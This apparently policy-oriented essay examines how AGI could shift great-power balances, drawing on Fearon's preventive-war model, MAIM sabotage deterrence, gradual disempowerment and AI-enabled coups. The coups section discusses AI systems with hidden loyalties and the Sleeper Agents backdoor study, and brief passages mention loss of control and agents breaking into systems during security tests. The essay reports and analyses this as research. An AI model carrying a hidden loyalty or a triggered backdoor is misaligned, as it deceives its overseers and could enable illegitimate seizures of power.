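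Fearon offers a countermeasure for almost every threat, but the threatened state also has to put it in place before the threat arrives. A new class of missile submarine takes well over a decade to design and build. If the leader's research ran at ten times today's speed, it would make a century of progress in the first ten years of that programme. The real gap would be smaller, because the leader would have to build its own new weapons too. Fearon allows that a state might gain a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a while, if it could repair every flaw in its own networks while disabling an enemy's communications, but he says he does not know whether this is realistic.

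His argument is also mainly about conquest and coercion. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it broke up in 1991. The warheads had kept foreign armies out, but could not stop its republics from leaving or its economy from failing. A nuclear state that fell far behind in AGI could be safe from invasion and still lose its markets, allies and much of its influence.

More than 180 states have no nuclear weapons. Some rely on an ally's promise to protect them, while others have none. Fearon expects AGI to matter more in wars against these countries, much as early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses that AGI would help defenders more than attackers once both sides had it, because attackers have to cross open ground and would face more accurate fire. This would do little to protect a country whose enemy gets AGI first.

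### Turning capability into power

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI arrives and examines what the United States or China could do with it. It concludes that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The system would have to perform specific, important tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and in some cases it might not lead to dominance at all.

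Suppose AGI designed a much better sensor for finding submarines. A navy would still have to choose a version, pay for a factory, place thousands of sensors across an ocean and train crews to act on the results. Fearon likewise argues that even a brilliant design for drone swarms would require thousands of small decisions, in factories and then in the armed forces, by people with conflicting interests. He suspects that the biggest military gains will go to whichever country uses AGI to overhaul its arms industry, and that success will depend more on the country's politics than on its AI.

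CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and more productive capacity
- greater influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems act against their makers' intentions
- political effects that follow from the rest

Some of these could weaken the country that built AGI first. For example, a government that lost control of its own systems would have less power to use abroad.

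An early AGI that mainly advises people would be the hardest to convert into military power. Conversion would be easier if later systems could run factories, negotiate contracts and crew ships, but people would still have to give them authority over budgets and weapons, and a cautious government might take years to do that. The delay would give rivals time to respond, so the difficulty of conversion affects the risk of war as well as its outcome.

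CNAS also questions whether the United States and China are pursuing the same goal. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the guiding goal for Chinese AI developers that it is for Silicon Valley, and it might never be. A Chinese government that cared mostly about using AI in its factories would have less reason to panic about an American lead.

### Why states fight wars they know are wasteful

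The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in 1958. He argued that industrialisation changes the relative power of states faster than the international order can adjust, and that war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger becomes as powerful as the dominant state. Graham Allison later popularised a similar idea as the "Thucydides Trap", after the Greek historian who wrote that Sparta went to war because it feared Athens's growing power. Allison counted 16 cases in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Critics dispute his choice of cases.

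Neither theory fully explains why the two sides don't make a deal. If both know that one would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over a territory, they could split the territory 60–40 and avoid the deaths and expense of fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two main reasons why rational states might still fight. They may disagree about who is stronger, because each hides its real strength and has reasons to bluff. Or they may agree about who is stronger but be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, which he calls a commitment problem.

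A large power shift, meaning a change in how well two states would fare in a war against each other, creates a commitment problem. The rising state wants to avoid war while it is weak, so it offers generous terms. But it will be able to demand better terms once it is strong, and no world government can hold it to the old ones. The declining state may therefore start a preventive war, fighting now because it expects its rival to be stronger later.

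Fearon argues that a declining state may start a preventive war because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it does not expect to be attacked. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of the Gulf's oil would have given it a great deal of bargaining power.

### A worked example

A simplified version of Fearon's model shows how large the shift has to be. Two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year, and whoever wins a war keeps it for good. The declining state would win a war today with probability p, but next year its chance falls to p − d and stays there. War costs it c, and it values each year at r times the year before. It fights now if

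p/(1 − r) − c > 1 + r × ((p − d)/(1 − r) − c)

The left side is the value of fighting now. If r is 0.9, owning the prize permanently is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. With a 60 per cent chance of winning and losses of 2 from the war, fighting is worth 6 − 2 = 4.

The right side is the most the declining state can expect from peace. The rising state can hand over all of this year's prize, which is worth 1. From next year it will offer only as much as the declining state could expect from a war begun then. If the declining state's chance of winning falls by 5 percentage points, peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × (5.5 − 2), or 4.15. That is more than the 4 it can expect from fighting now, so it accepts. If its chance falls by 20 points, peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × (4 − 2), or 2.8, and it fights. War now and peace are worth the same to it when its chance falls by about 6.7 points.

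Both sides know the war is wasteful. If the rising state also loses 2 by fighting, war leaves the declining state with 4 and the rising state with 2, out of a prize worth 10. Sharing the prize equally every year would give each of them 5. But after a 20-point shift, the rising state could demand terms worth 8 and leave its rival with 2, so the rival cannot believe its promise to keep sharing equally.

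| Cost of war to the declining state | Value of fighting now | Smallest shift that brings war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 4 | 6.7 points |
| 4 | 2 | 8.9 points |
| 5 or more | 1 or less | none |

Once the losses from war reach 5, fighting is worth at most 1 to the declining state. It can get that much without fighting by taking the whole prize this year and conceding everything afterwards, so no shift in power makes war worthwhile.

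The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. When war costs 2, a 20-point shift in one year leads to war, but the same shift spread evenly over ten years does not, because at 2 points a year the rising state can always offer enough to keep the peace. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives the general rule that bargaining breaks down when the shift in one period is larger than the surplus from peace, which is what remains of the prize after each side gets as much as it could by fighting. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell, 2004) had identified the same mechanism in models of revolutions and civil wars. If AGI packed ten years of military change into one, states might be unable to negotiate over a shift that they could otherwise have settled peacefully.

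### Nuclear war and the size of the prize

Nuclear weapons greatly increase the losses from war, but in this model, whether that rules out preventive war depends on how the losses compare with the value of the prize. A nuclear war over an uninhabited island might cause losses hundreds of times the island's annual value, and no sane government would fight it. A ruler who expected to lose power, and perhaps his life, would value the prize much more, so the losses from the same war would seem smaller by comparison.

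Claims that AGI could bring world domination are dangerous even if they are false, because a government that believes a rival's lead will end its independence may conclude that it has nothing to lose by going to war. It would have little reason to risk war if it expected only to lose some exports.

The model leaves out allies, domestic politics and uncertainty, so it cannot estimate the probability of a real war. The historical evidence is mixed. A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, consider large and rapid shifts in economic power very rare. They also note that in the standard models rising states keep the peace while they grow, yet Germany and Japan were weaker, rising states when they went to war in the Second World War.

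Japan attacked the United States in 1941, a few months after the Americans cut off its oil. A country that loses access to advanced chips might also conclude that its prospects will only get worse. The analogy is loose, since Japan's navy could not have operated for long without oil, while a country without the best chips can still run its economy and its armed forces.

An advantage from striking first can also cause war. Suppose each side would win 70 per cent of the time if it attacked first, but only 30 per cent of the time if the other did. In Fearon's model, no stable peace exists if the two sides' combined costs of war are less than 40 per cent of the value of the prize, which is the difference between these chances. Powell treats this as another power shift, because a state that holds back gives its rival the advantage.

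Cyber weapons could create pressure to strike first if they worked only until the victim repaired the flaw they exploited. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 thought it very important to attack first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such an advantage more plausibly leaves less room for compromise once a crisis has begun.

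### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks on model training and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in roughly this position, and they want governments to make it more stable by spelling out what would provoke an attack.

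The idea has some support in theory. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies power shifts that a state causes by deciding to arm. If rivals can see the programme and would rather fight than accept the result, the state expects an attack, so it doesn't arm and war is avoided. War becomes possible when rivals can't see clearly whether the state is arming. The paper applies this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which aimed to stop weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

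Satellites can detect a large AI data centre, which may use as much electricity as a city, but not a new algorithm that makes its chips ten times more productive. A threat of sabotage might therefore discourage data-centre construction while encouraging secret research. It could also lead to attacks on projects that were never close to superintelligence.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage even though both would grow faster if they cooperated. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes made the rivalry worse. Cooperation to stop the technology spreading became possible when Root added growing shared dangers, such as misuse and misalignment. These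 results depend on Root's payoffs, and a prisoner's dilemma leads to mutual sabotage by definition, so the model is more useful for showing what might change the outcome than for predicting it.

Past attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that sabotage delays them but may not stop them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret weapons programme. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. Neither country had a nuclear weapon to retaliate with. When the Kennedy administration considered action against China's nuclear programme in 1963, it sounded out the Soviet Union without success and did not act. China tested its first bomb the following year.

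Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) raise the related objection that existing models of commitment problems explain why a war starts but not how fighting removes its cause. If one side can rebuild what it has lost, fighting only delays the shift in power. A state that relied on sabotage to stop AGI might have to attack repeatedly, risking escalation each time.

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same 2025 collection as Fearon, identifies further difficulties. Attackers could target chip factories, power lines or individual researchers as well as data centres, which leaves a lot to defend. Retaliation deters an attacker only if the victim can work out who was responsible, which is hard with cyberattacks and covert sabotage. The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter a country that is losing the race, because it would gladly see both sides' AI projects destroyed.

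*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* says MAIM started a necessary debate, but recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Restraint has the same commitment problem as any other bargain, since a state that pauses development has to trust its rival not to continue in secret. Its advantage is that an agreement can break down without an attack.

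### What leaders believe

Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI affect the risk of war more than its actual capabilities do. A government may attack if it thinks its rival will soon be able to launch a disarming first strike, even if such a strike is impossible. He advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. He doubts that the American government could control this message, since AI companies have strong commercial reasons to promote their products as revolutionary.

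RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants considered how the United States should respond if China reached AGI first. How much they thought the first country would gain affected how seriously they considered measures that might destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity were inclined to act against Chinese AI. The exercise is weak evidence about what leaders would do, because participants did not face the consequences of a real war, but it supports Mueller's view that beliefs matter.

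Mueller also points out that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first. If Chinese leaders expected to copy the technology and use it better, an attack on American laboratories would destroy the research they hoped to steal. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that fast development could be safer than slow if governments can follow each other's progress through published tests and computing power use. AGI itself might then help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret their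 actions.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger. Companies in a hurry already cut corners on safety, and a state that believes its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear forces may feel it has to strike first.

Openness could reduce the misunderstanding that Kreps discusses, but it would not solve a commitment problem. In the worked example, the two states fight even though both know exactly how strong they are and how fast the balance is changing. Openness would help most if it showed that the two countries were nearly equal, because neither would then expect a large shift in power. If it showed one country pulling rapidly ahead, it could give the other a reason to attack while it still had a chance. A fast race is therefore safer only if the leading countries reach AGI at nearly the same time.

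### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI. The strategy is not designed to win the race or slow it down. It draws on measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, in which both superpowers built forces that could survive, or "ride out", a surprise attack and still retaliate.

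Under the Rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient, for instance by spreading computing power over more sites and keeping spare equipment. It would also develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals produced them. In terms of the worked example, resilience makes sabotage less attractive because an attack would achieve less, and countermeasures make the power shift smaller because a rival's breakthrough would do less to change who would win a war.

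This approach does not require anyone to predict when AGI will arrive or to trust a rival's promises, but it costs money in advance. Mueller notes in an earlier paper that private companies own most of the American AI industry and might resist paying for protection that makes them less efficient. Rideout could also fail if new weapons appeared faster than the armed forces could develop and install countermeasures, the same timing problem that weakens Fearon's reply.

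Rideout conflicts with MAIM because it tries to make data centres hard to disable, while MAIM works only if rivals can still damage them. Mueller sees this conflict in any attempt to combine defence with reassurance, since a country cannot fully protect its AI industry while leaving it exposed to prove its good intentions.

The better choice depends largely on whether Fearon is right. If a rival is confident that its nuclear weapons will survive, it can tolerate well-protected American data centres, because the worst it faces is a loss of influence. If it believes Aschenbrenner, the same protection will look like preparation for world domination. It might then attack before the defences are finished, because each improvement would make it less able to prevent that domination.

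## What happens when a state no longer needs its people

Nuclear weapons may keep foreign armies out, but they don't make a government answer to its own citizens. Most governments need their citizens to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which gives citizens some power to demand rights in return.

This bargain is seldom written down. A parliament that votes money for a war can insist on a say in how the king spends it, workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Dictators also need police officers and clerks who turn up for work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) suggests that this dependence may have done more than elections to keep states in line with what people want. The paper adds that its importance is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

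Governments have stopped needing particular groups before. Japan's samurai lived on hereditary stipends because they were the country's soldiers. In 1873 a new government introduced conscription, and Carvalho notes that the best swordsmen in the world were no match for peasants with modern rifles. Within four years the government had abolished the stipends, banned samurai from wearing swords in public and crushed their last major revolt. But it then had to satisfy the conscripts who had replaced the samurai, and by 1925 all adult men in Japan could vote. If machines replaced the soldiers, no new group would gain that leverage.

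### The rise and fall of the mass army

The need for soldiers has already risen and fallen once. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012 working paper, published in a journal in 2014) gathers army sizes for 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 and analyses 443 observations, each covering one country in one year of war.

Before railways, an army had to carry its supplies or take food from the land it crossed, so an army of millions would soon have starved. France made the first major military use of railways in 1859. Great powers at war averaged about 180,000 troops in the eighteenth century, 480,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth. France had more than 15 per cent of its population in uniform during the First World War.

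Onorato and his co-authors estimate that the share of people in uniform in wartime more than doubled after 1859, rising by about 2 percentage points. It fell by about the same amount after 1970, when missiles could hit distant targets accurately. They found no clear change across the great powers after 1789, although historians often credit the French Revolution with creating the mass army. Universal conscription also spread with the railways. In most countries the middle classes and the rich could avoid service until late in the nineteenth century, often by paying for a substitute.

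The evidence on railways is strong. Each extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with roughly 32,000 to 44,000 more troops, depending on the controls used, and the pattern also held in a wider sample of 60 countries. The evidence on missiles is much weaker, because great powers have fought few wars since 1970 and the link between missiles and smaller armies disappears if the two world wars are excluded. Countries that acquired cruise missiles were also not clearly more likely to end conscription.

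Onorato and colleagues found that democracies put a larger share of their people in uniform, by about 1.3 percentage points, as we would expect if states traded the vote for military service. A handful of countries also adopted universal suffrage around the First World War. But none of this proves that mass armies won people the vote. Rights could instead have led to larger armies, since people may be more willing to fight for a state that gives them a say.

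Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the people it no longer drafted. In the last quarter of the twentieth century, after armies had shrunk, far more countries became democracies than stopped being democracies. Perhaps rights outlast the need that produced them, or perhaps governments still needed people as workers and taxpayers enough to respect their rights. Past experience cannot show which explanation is right, because no large country has stopped needing soldiers, workers and taxpayers all at once.

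### Oil and democracy

Some governments already manage with little money from taxpayers. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil. Oil money lets a ruler keep taxes low, buy off critics and pay for a large security service, so the ruler has less reason to offer people a say.

Michael Ross tested this idea in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other factors. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). An oil state might have been undemocratic for other reasons long before it found oil, so they compared each country with itself over long periods. Countries did not generally become more authoritarian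 as they came to rely more on resources, and many of the estimates linked greater reliance to more democracy.

Ross and Jørgen Andersen later replied that the effect depends on who gets the money. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries. Andersen and Ross found that oil had hindered democracy since then, though not before. If they are right, AI would free a government from depending on its citizens only if the government captured the profits. If AI companies kept most of the money, today's oil states would be a poor guide to what would happen, and the companies' power would be the greater concern.

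Oil states also differ greatly in how they treat their people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

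Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats that rulers faced. Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970 during a left-wing rebellion in the province of Dhofar, which gave him good reason to win people over with schools and clinics. On this account, Omanis did well because they could have overthrown him. An automated army and police force could take away that power as well.

### The intelligence curse

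Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend this reasoning to AGI. Their "intelligence curse" is the loss of incentives to invest in people once machines can do people's work. Governments build schools, roads and fair courts partly because productive citizens bring in more tax, and companies pay high salaries because they need skilled staff. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would get no financial return from a new school.

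Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one affecting oil states. Oil can run out, so its owners have a long-term reason to develop the rest of the economy. Oil states also need people to work in their ministries and armies. AI would keep improving, and with good enough robots it could replace those people too.

The essays also offer a way to tell whether the curse is taking hold. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If revenue from AI companies and other firms grew to a similar share in rich countries, their governments would depend less on workers for money. There was no obvious sign of this when the essays appeared, and workers' share of American GDP has stayed close to 60 per cent for more than a century.

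The Democratic Republic of Congo, one of Drago and Laine's main examples, is a weak one. They note that most people there are extremely poor despite $24 trillion of untapped minerals, but minerals still in the ground bring a government no income, and the country's long wars explain much of its poverty.

A bigger difficulty is that governments also spend money on people who bring in very little. Pensioners pay less tax than workers, seldom fight and mostly do not work, but because they vote in large numbers, few groups benefit more from modern democracies. Drago and Laine accept that people matter to those in power both for their economic value and because they can remove leaders from office. AGI would directly remove only their economic value. Pensioners are not a perfect test, though, because workers support them and expect to become pensioners themselves. Nobody knows how a democracy would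 treat its citizens if nearly all of them were in the position of pensioners.

### Taxing machines instead of wages

Personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in about half of tax revenue in the average OECD country, and most of that comes from wages. If income moved from workers to the owners of machines, governments would have to raise the money from other sources.

In a hypothetical economy with an output of 100, workers receive 60 and owners of capital receive 40. The government taxes wages at 30 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent. AI then cuts workers' share of output to 20 per cent.

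| | Before AI | After AI, no growth | After AI, output doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Capital income | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Tax on capital income | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 18 | 36 |

Without growth, revenue falls by a quarter. The government could make up the loss by raising the tax on capital from 15 to 22.5 per cent, which is well within the range governments already charge.

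Supporting the people who lost their wages would cost much more. Workers took home 42 before AI and 14 afterwards. To replace that lost income and keep paying for existing services, the government would have to tax capital at 57.5 per cent. If output doubled, a rate of about 16 per cent would cover both. The tax rate needed therefore depends heavily on whether AI produces rapid growth or mainly replaces workers with machines that are only slightly cheaper.

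The example assumes that the government can tax the income. Owners can move profits abroad much more easily than workers can move, although they cannot easily move data centres and power stations. A country that rents its AI from foreign companies might lose revenue from wage taxes without gaining much from profit taxes. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have suggested relying more on consumption taxes at first, then taxing AI systems directly if those systems come to use a large part of the economy's resources themselves.

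Any of these taxes might keep a government solvent, but it would not restore the bargain and could make the political problem worse. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, a state that taxes AI and hands out the proceeds no longer depends on its citizens, while its citizens depend on it for their income. A consumption tax would not change this if people were spending money the state had given them.

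### Losing influence gradually

The intelligence curse is mainly about powerful people losing their reasons to care about everyone else. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, people lose influence even if nobody intends it. Companies replace managers with AI because their competitors have. Ministries use it because it finds fraud and drafts rules faster than officials do. Politicians still compete in elections, but they rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Voters could then replace the politicians without changing many decisions.

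Kulveit and his co-authors examine how states depend on citizens for taxes, security forces and the law. A government cannot badly mistreat the population from which it recruits its soldiers, because those soldiers may let someone else overthrow it. Individual soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. Automated forces would weaken both limits, and AI surveillance might allow a government to stop protests before they grew. If AI also drafted and interpreted the law, people might be unable to challenge a decision without AI of their own.

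In the milder outcome, people remain rich but gradually lose influence over what the economy produces and what the state does. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until many can no longer afford necessities. According to the paper, nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

The part of this argument about competition fits states least well. A company that refuses to use AI may go bankrupt, but states rarely disappear because they are inefficient. If Fearon is right about deterrence, a democracy with nuclear weapons could keep human judges, police and soldiers and still be very hard to conquer, though it would grow more slowly and have less influence abroad. A small state without nuclear weapons or a reliable ally would have less freedom to keep humans in these jobs.

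The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress, explicitly or implicitly. If AI stopped improving when it could do half of all office work, people would still do the other half and could withhold that work. However, good wages during the transition would not show that people will remain necessary. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first because people become more valuable in the tasks machines can't yet do, then collapse while there are still some tasks that only people can do.

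### Coups that need fewer people

A small group could also take power suddenly, though today it would need many people to help or at least stand aside. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but the commandos they were counting on to storm the Russian parliament building refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Such refusals do not always work. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the Chinese government found other officers who would.

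Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider how advanced AI could remove this obstacle. They focus on systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report, names the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt such a coup, and warns that it could happen even in an established democracy. The report identifies three sources of risk:

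- **AI workforces loyal to one person.** A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only him, so nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order.
- **Hidden loyalties.** Someone who helped to build an AI system could make it secretly serve them. It would behave normally until long after an army or ministry had come to rely on it.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to gain an advantage that nobody else could match.

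*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three paths to power: taking over an existing army, creating a private automated force, and, for an elected leader, gradually removing checks and balances. The third seems the most likely to come first. Elected leaders have often done it without AI, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela, and AI would only have to make it easier. A private army would need factories and land, which are hard to hide.

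Some experimental evidence suggests that hidden loyalties could be difficult to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The researchers had planted this simple trigger themselves, though, and inserting security flaws is a long way from helping to plan a coup.

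Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers set and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several groups. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers more closely and buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers.

The benefit of using several suppliers depends on how the government combines their systems. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 5 per cent chance of selling a system with a hidden loyalty. If all three systems must approve any use of force, the chance that all of them are compromised is about 1 in 8,000. If each system instead controls a third of the army, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 14 per cent, and a third of an army may be enough for a coup. Sharing the most advanced systems makes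 a monopoly harder to keep but gives more people the chance to misuse them.

Automated forces could also make coups harder. Drago and Laine are uncertain about the overall effect, because fewer people would have to agree to an attack, but programmers could build limits into the forces' software. A robot that could not obey an order to attack parliament would be more reliable than a frightened conscript. The weak point would then be whoever had the authority to change the software. Dividing that authority among the legislature, the courts and the armed forces would restore some of the need for agreement that now comes from relying on human soldiers.

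### What citizens would still have

People would still have votes and property, and could still organise, when their work first lost its value. Constitutions are hard to change, and most politicians in a democracy need votes whether or not the voters pay tax. Without jobs, people would also have more time for politics, as Drago and Laine acknowledge.

Some of these forms of power are more secure than others. A strike achieves little if nobody needs the strikers, though boycotts, lawsuits and mass protests could still work for a while. Property would protect people who had enough of it, but the poorer half of American households own only about 2.5 per cent of household wealth. Votes protect people only as long as leaders respect the results. Carvalho fears that rich and powerful people would have reason to undo public education and other twentieth-century reforms once they no longer depended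 on everyone else. He presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.

Norway is the most encouraging precedent. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen, and the country is among the most democratic in the world. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, points out that Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials, working courts and a critical press when it found oil. A 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which they also cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

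Norway is a limited precedent because its state still needs its people. Oil provides less than a third of the state's revenue, and most adults have jobs and pay tax. Norway's experience shows that a democracy can handle a huge windfall under these conditions, but it is not evidence that a democracy would last if the state no longer needed its people.

People in established democracies would probably be the best protected at first, because courts, parties and a free press could defend themselves for some time after the economic reasons for tolerating them had weakened. People in autocracies have more to lose from automated security forces, because the threat of revolt is often the main reason their rulers take any notice of them. The state would not necessarily become weaker in either case. A government with a secure income and machines that reliably obey it could control its territory more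 firmly than any government today, even if fewer people accepted its right to rule.

*The Intelligence Curse* argues that better institutions would not be stable on their own, because people could lose their economic importance during the reforms. Drago and Laine also want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and to give individuals control of their own AI systems. It is unclear how long these measures would work if a machine alone became cheaper and better than a person using one. People would not have to remain useful to receive a public share of the profits, but voters would have to secure that share while they still had the power to do so. Norway's parliament created its oil fund by law in 1990, six years before the government had any money to put in it.

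## Whether governments can keep up

A government with a secure income and machines that follow its orders could be stronger than any today, but only if it learns to use those machines in time. Samuel Hammond expects most democratic governments to be too slow. Laws could take effect after the technology has changed, courts and agencies could receive more claims than they can process, and small groups could acquire weapons that only states once had.

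### Why governments do what they do

In the second of his 2023 essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond starts from the economist Ronald Coase's explanation of why companies exist. A firm that hires an outside contractor has to find one, agree terms and check the work. When these transaction costs are high, the firm can do the job more cheaply itself. Hammond thinks governments grew for similar reasons, and gives pollution as one example.

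Suppose a factory's smoke does $50 of damage a year to each of 1,000 households, and a filter would cost $20,000 a year. The households would gain $30,000 by paying for the filter together. But if organising them costs $40 per household, or $40,000 in total, the deal never happens, so a law requiring filters does better. If AI agents could negotiate for each household at a cost of $1, the neighbours could settle the matter without a law.

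Hammond expects AI to cut the costs of bargaining, finding information and enforcing agreements all at once. From there his argument runs as follows:

1. Cheap AI gives people new ways to harm each other, such as convincing impersonation, and new ways to protect themselves.
2. Companies and households adopt it quickly, while procurement rules, court challenges and old computer systems hold governments back.
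3. Constitutional rights restrain governments more than companies, so the most intrusive monitoring moves into private hands.
4. People who can afford it buy private schooling, security and arbitration, and rely less on the public versions.
5. Slow governments break up or shrink to a few core tasks.

To illustrate the third step, Hammond imagines an almost perfect lie detector. The American constitution would stop the police from forcing a suspect to take the test. The law also bars most employers from requiring it, but a company could secretly film an employee's face and analyse the footage later. Hammond doubts anyone could enforce the ban.

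Even if bargaining were easy, there would still be reasons to have a government. Each household in the example would still prefer its neighbours to pay for the filter, and someone would have to act if the factory took the money and switched the filter off. Hammond partly agrees. He thinks that without a dramatic change in technology, a patchwork of private jurisdictions would be easy to conquer and would soon merge back into states.

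### Taxis in New York

Hammond uses ride-hailing as a real-world example. Cities used to license taxis partly because a passenger on the street could not judge a driver or a fare in advance. Uber and Lyft addressed this with ratings, tracking and upfront prices. In his third essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond writes that taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90 per cent to about 10 per cent in five years, which moved control of the market from a public commission to competing private platforms.

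Hammond gives no source for these figures, and the city's trip records suggest a smaller fall, with taxis still making roughly a quarter of trips in 2019. His claim about control is more doubtful. New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission licenses Uber's drivers as well as taxi drivers. In 2018 the city stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars and set a minimum pay rate for their drivers. The companies grew rapidly for several years before the city imposed these limits, and the old taxi trade never recovered, but the government did not give up control. The example supports Hammond's claim that governments are slow much better than his claim that they give way.

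### Three years of forecasts

Hammond also dated his predictions, which few writers on this subject do. Some of those for 2024 to 2027, such as the breakdown of "shared narratives", are too vague to score. Others are specific enough to check, although more than a year of the period remains.

He expected news organisations and Hollywood to be the first to fight AI. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, and Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025. The prediction was fairly safe, because Hollywood's writers were already on strike, partly over AI, when he published it.

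Hammond also expected AI agents to leak onto the internet and infect computers, which would remind experts of the Morris worm, a program that disabled thousands of machines in 1988. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests, which is close to what he described but on a smaller scale. He thought such attacks would help set off a worldwide rush to nationalise computing and telecommunications, but this has not happened. Private companies still own most large data centres, and many governments are competing to attract more.

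Hammond predicted that an explosion of AI-assisted lawsuits would overwhelm the courts between 2032 and 2035. The courts are not overwhelmed, but these lawsuits are already adding to their caseload, so the forecast seems to be coming true early.

### Lawsuits without lawyers

For two decades, people who represented themselves ("pro se" litigants) brought about 11 per cent of US federal civil cases, excluding those filed by prisoners. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million cases and found a sharp rise after 2022.

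| Measure | Before ChatGPT | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
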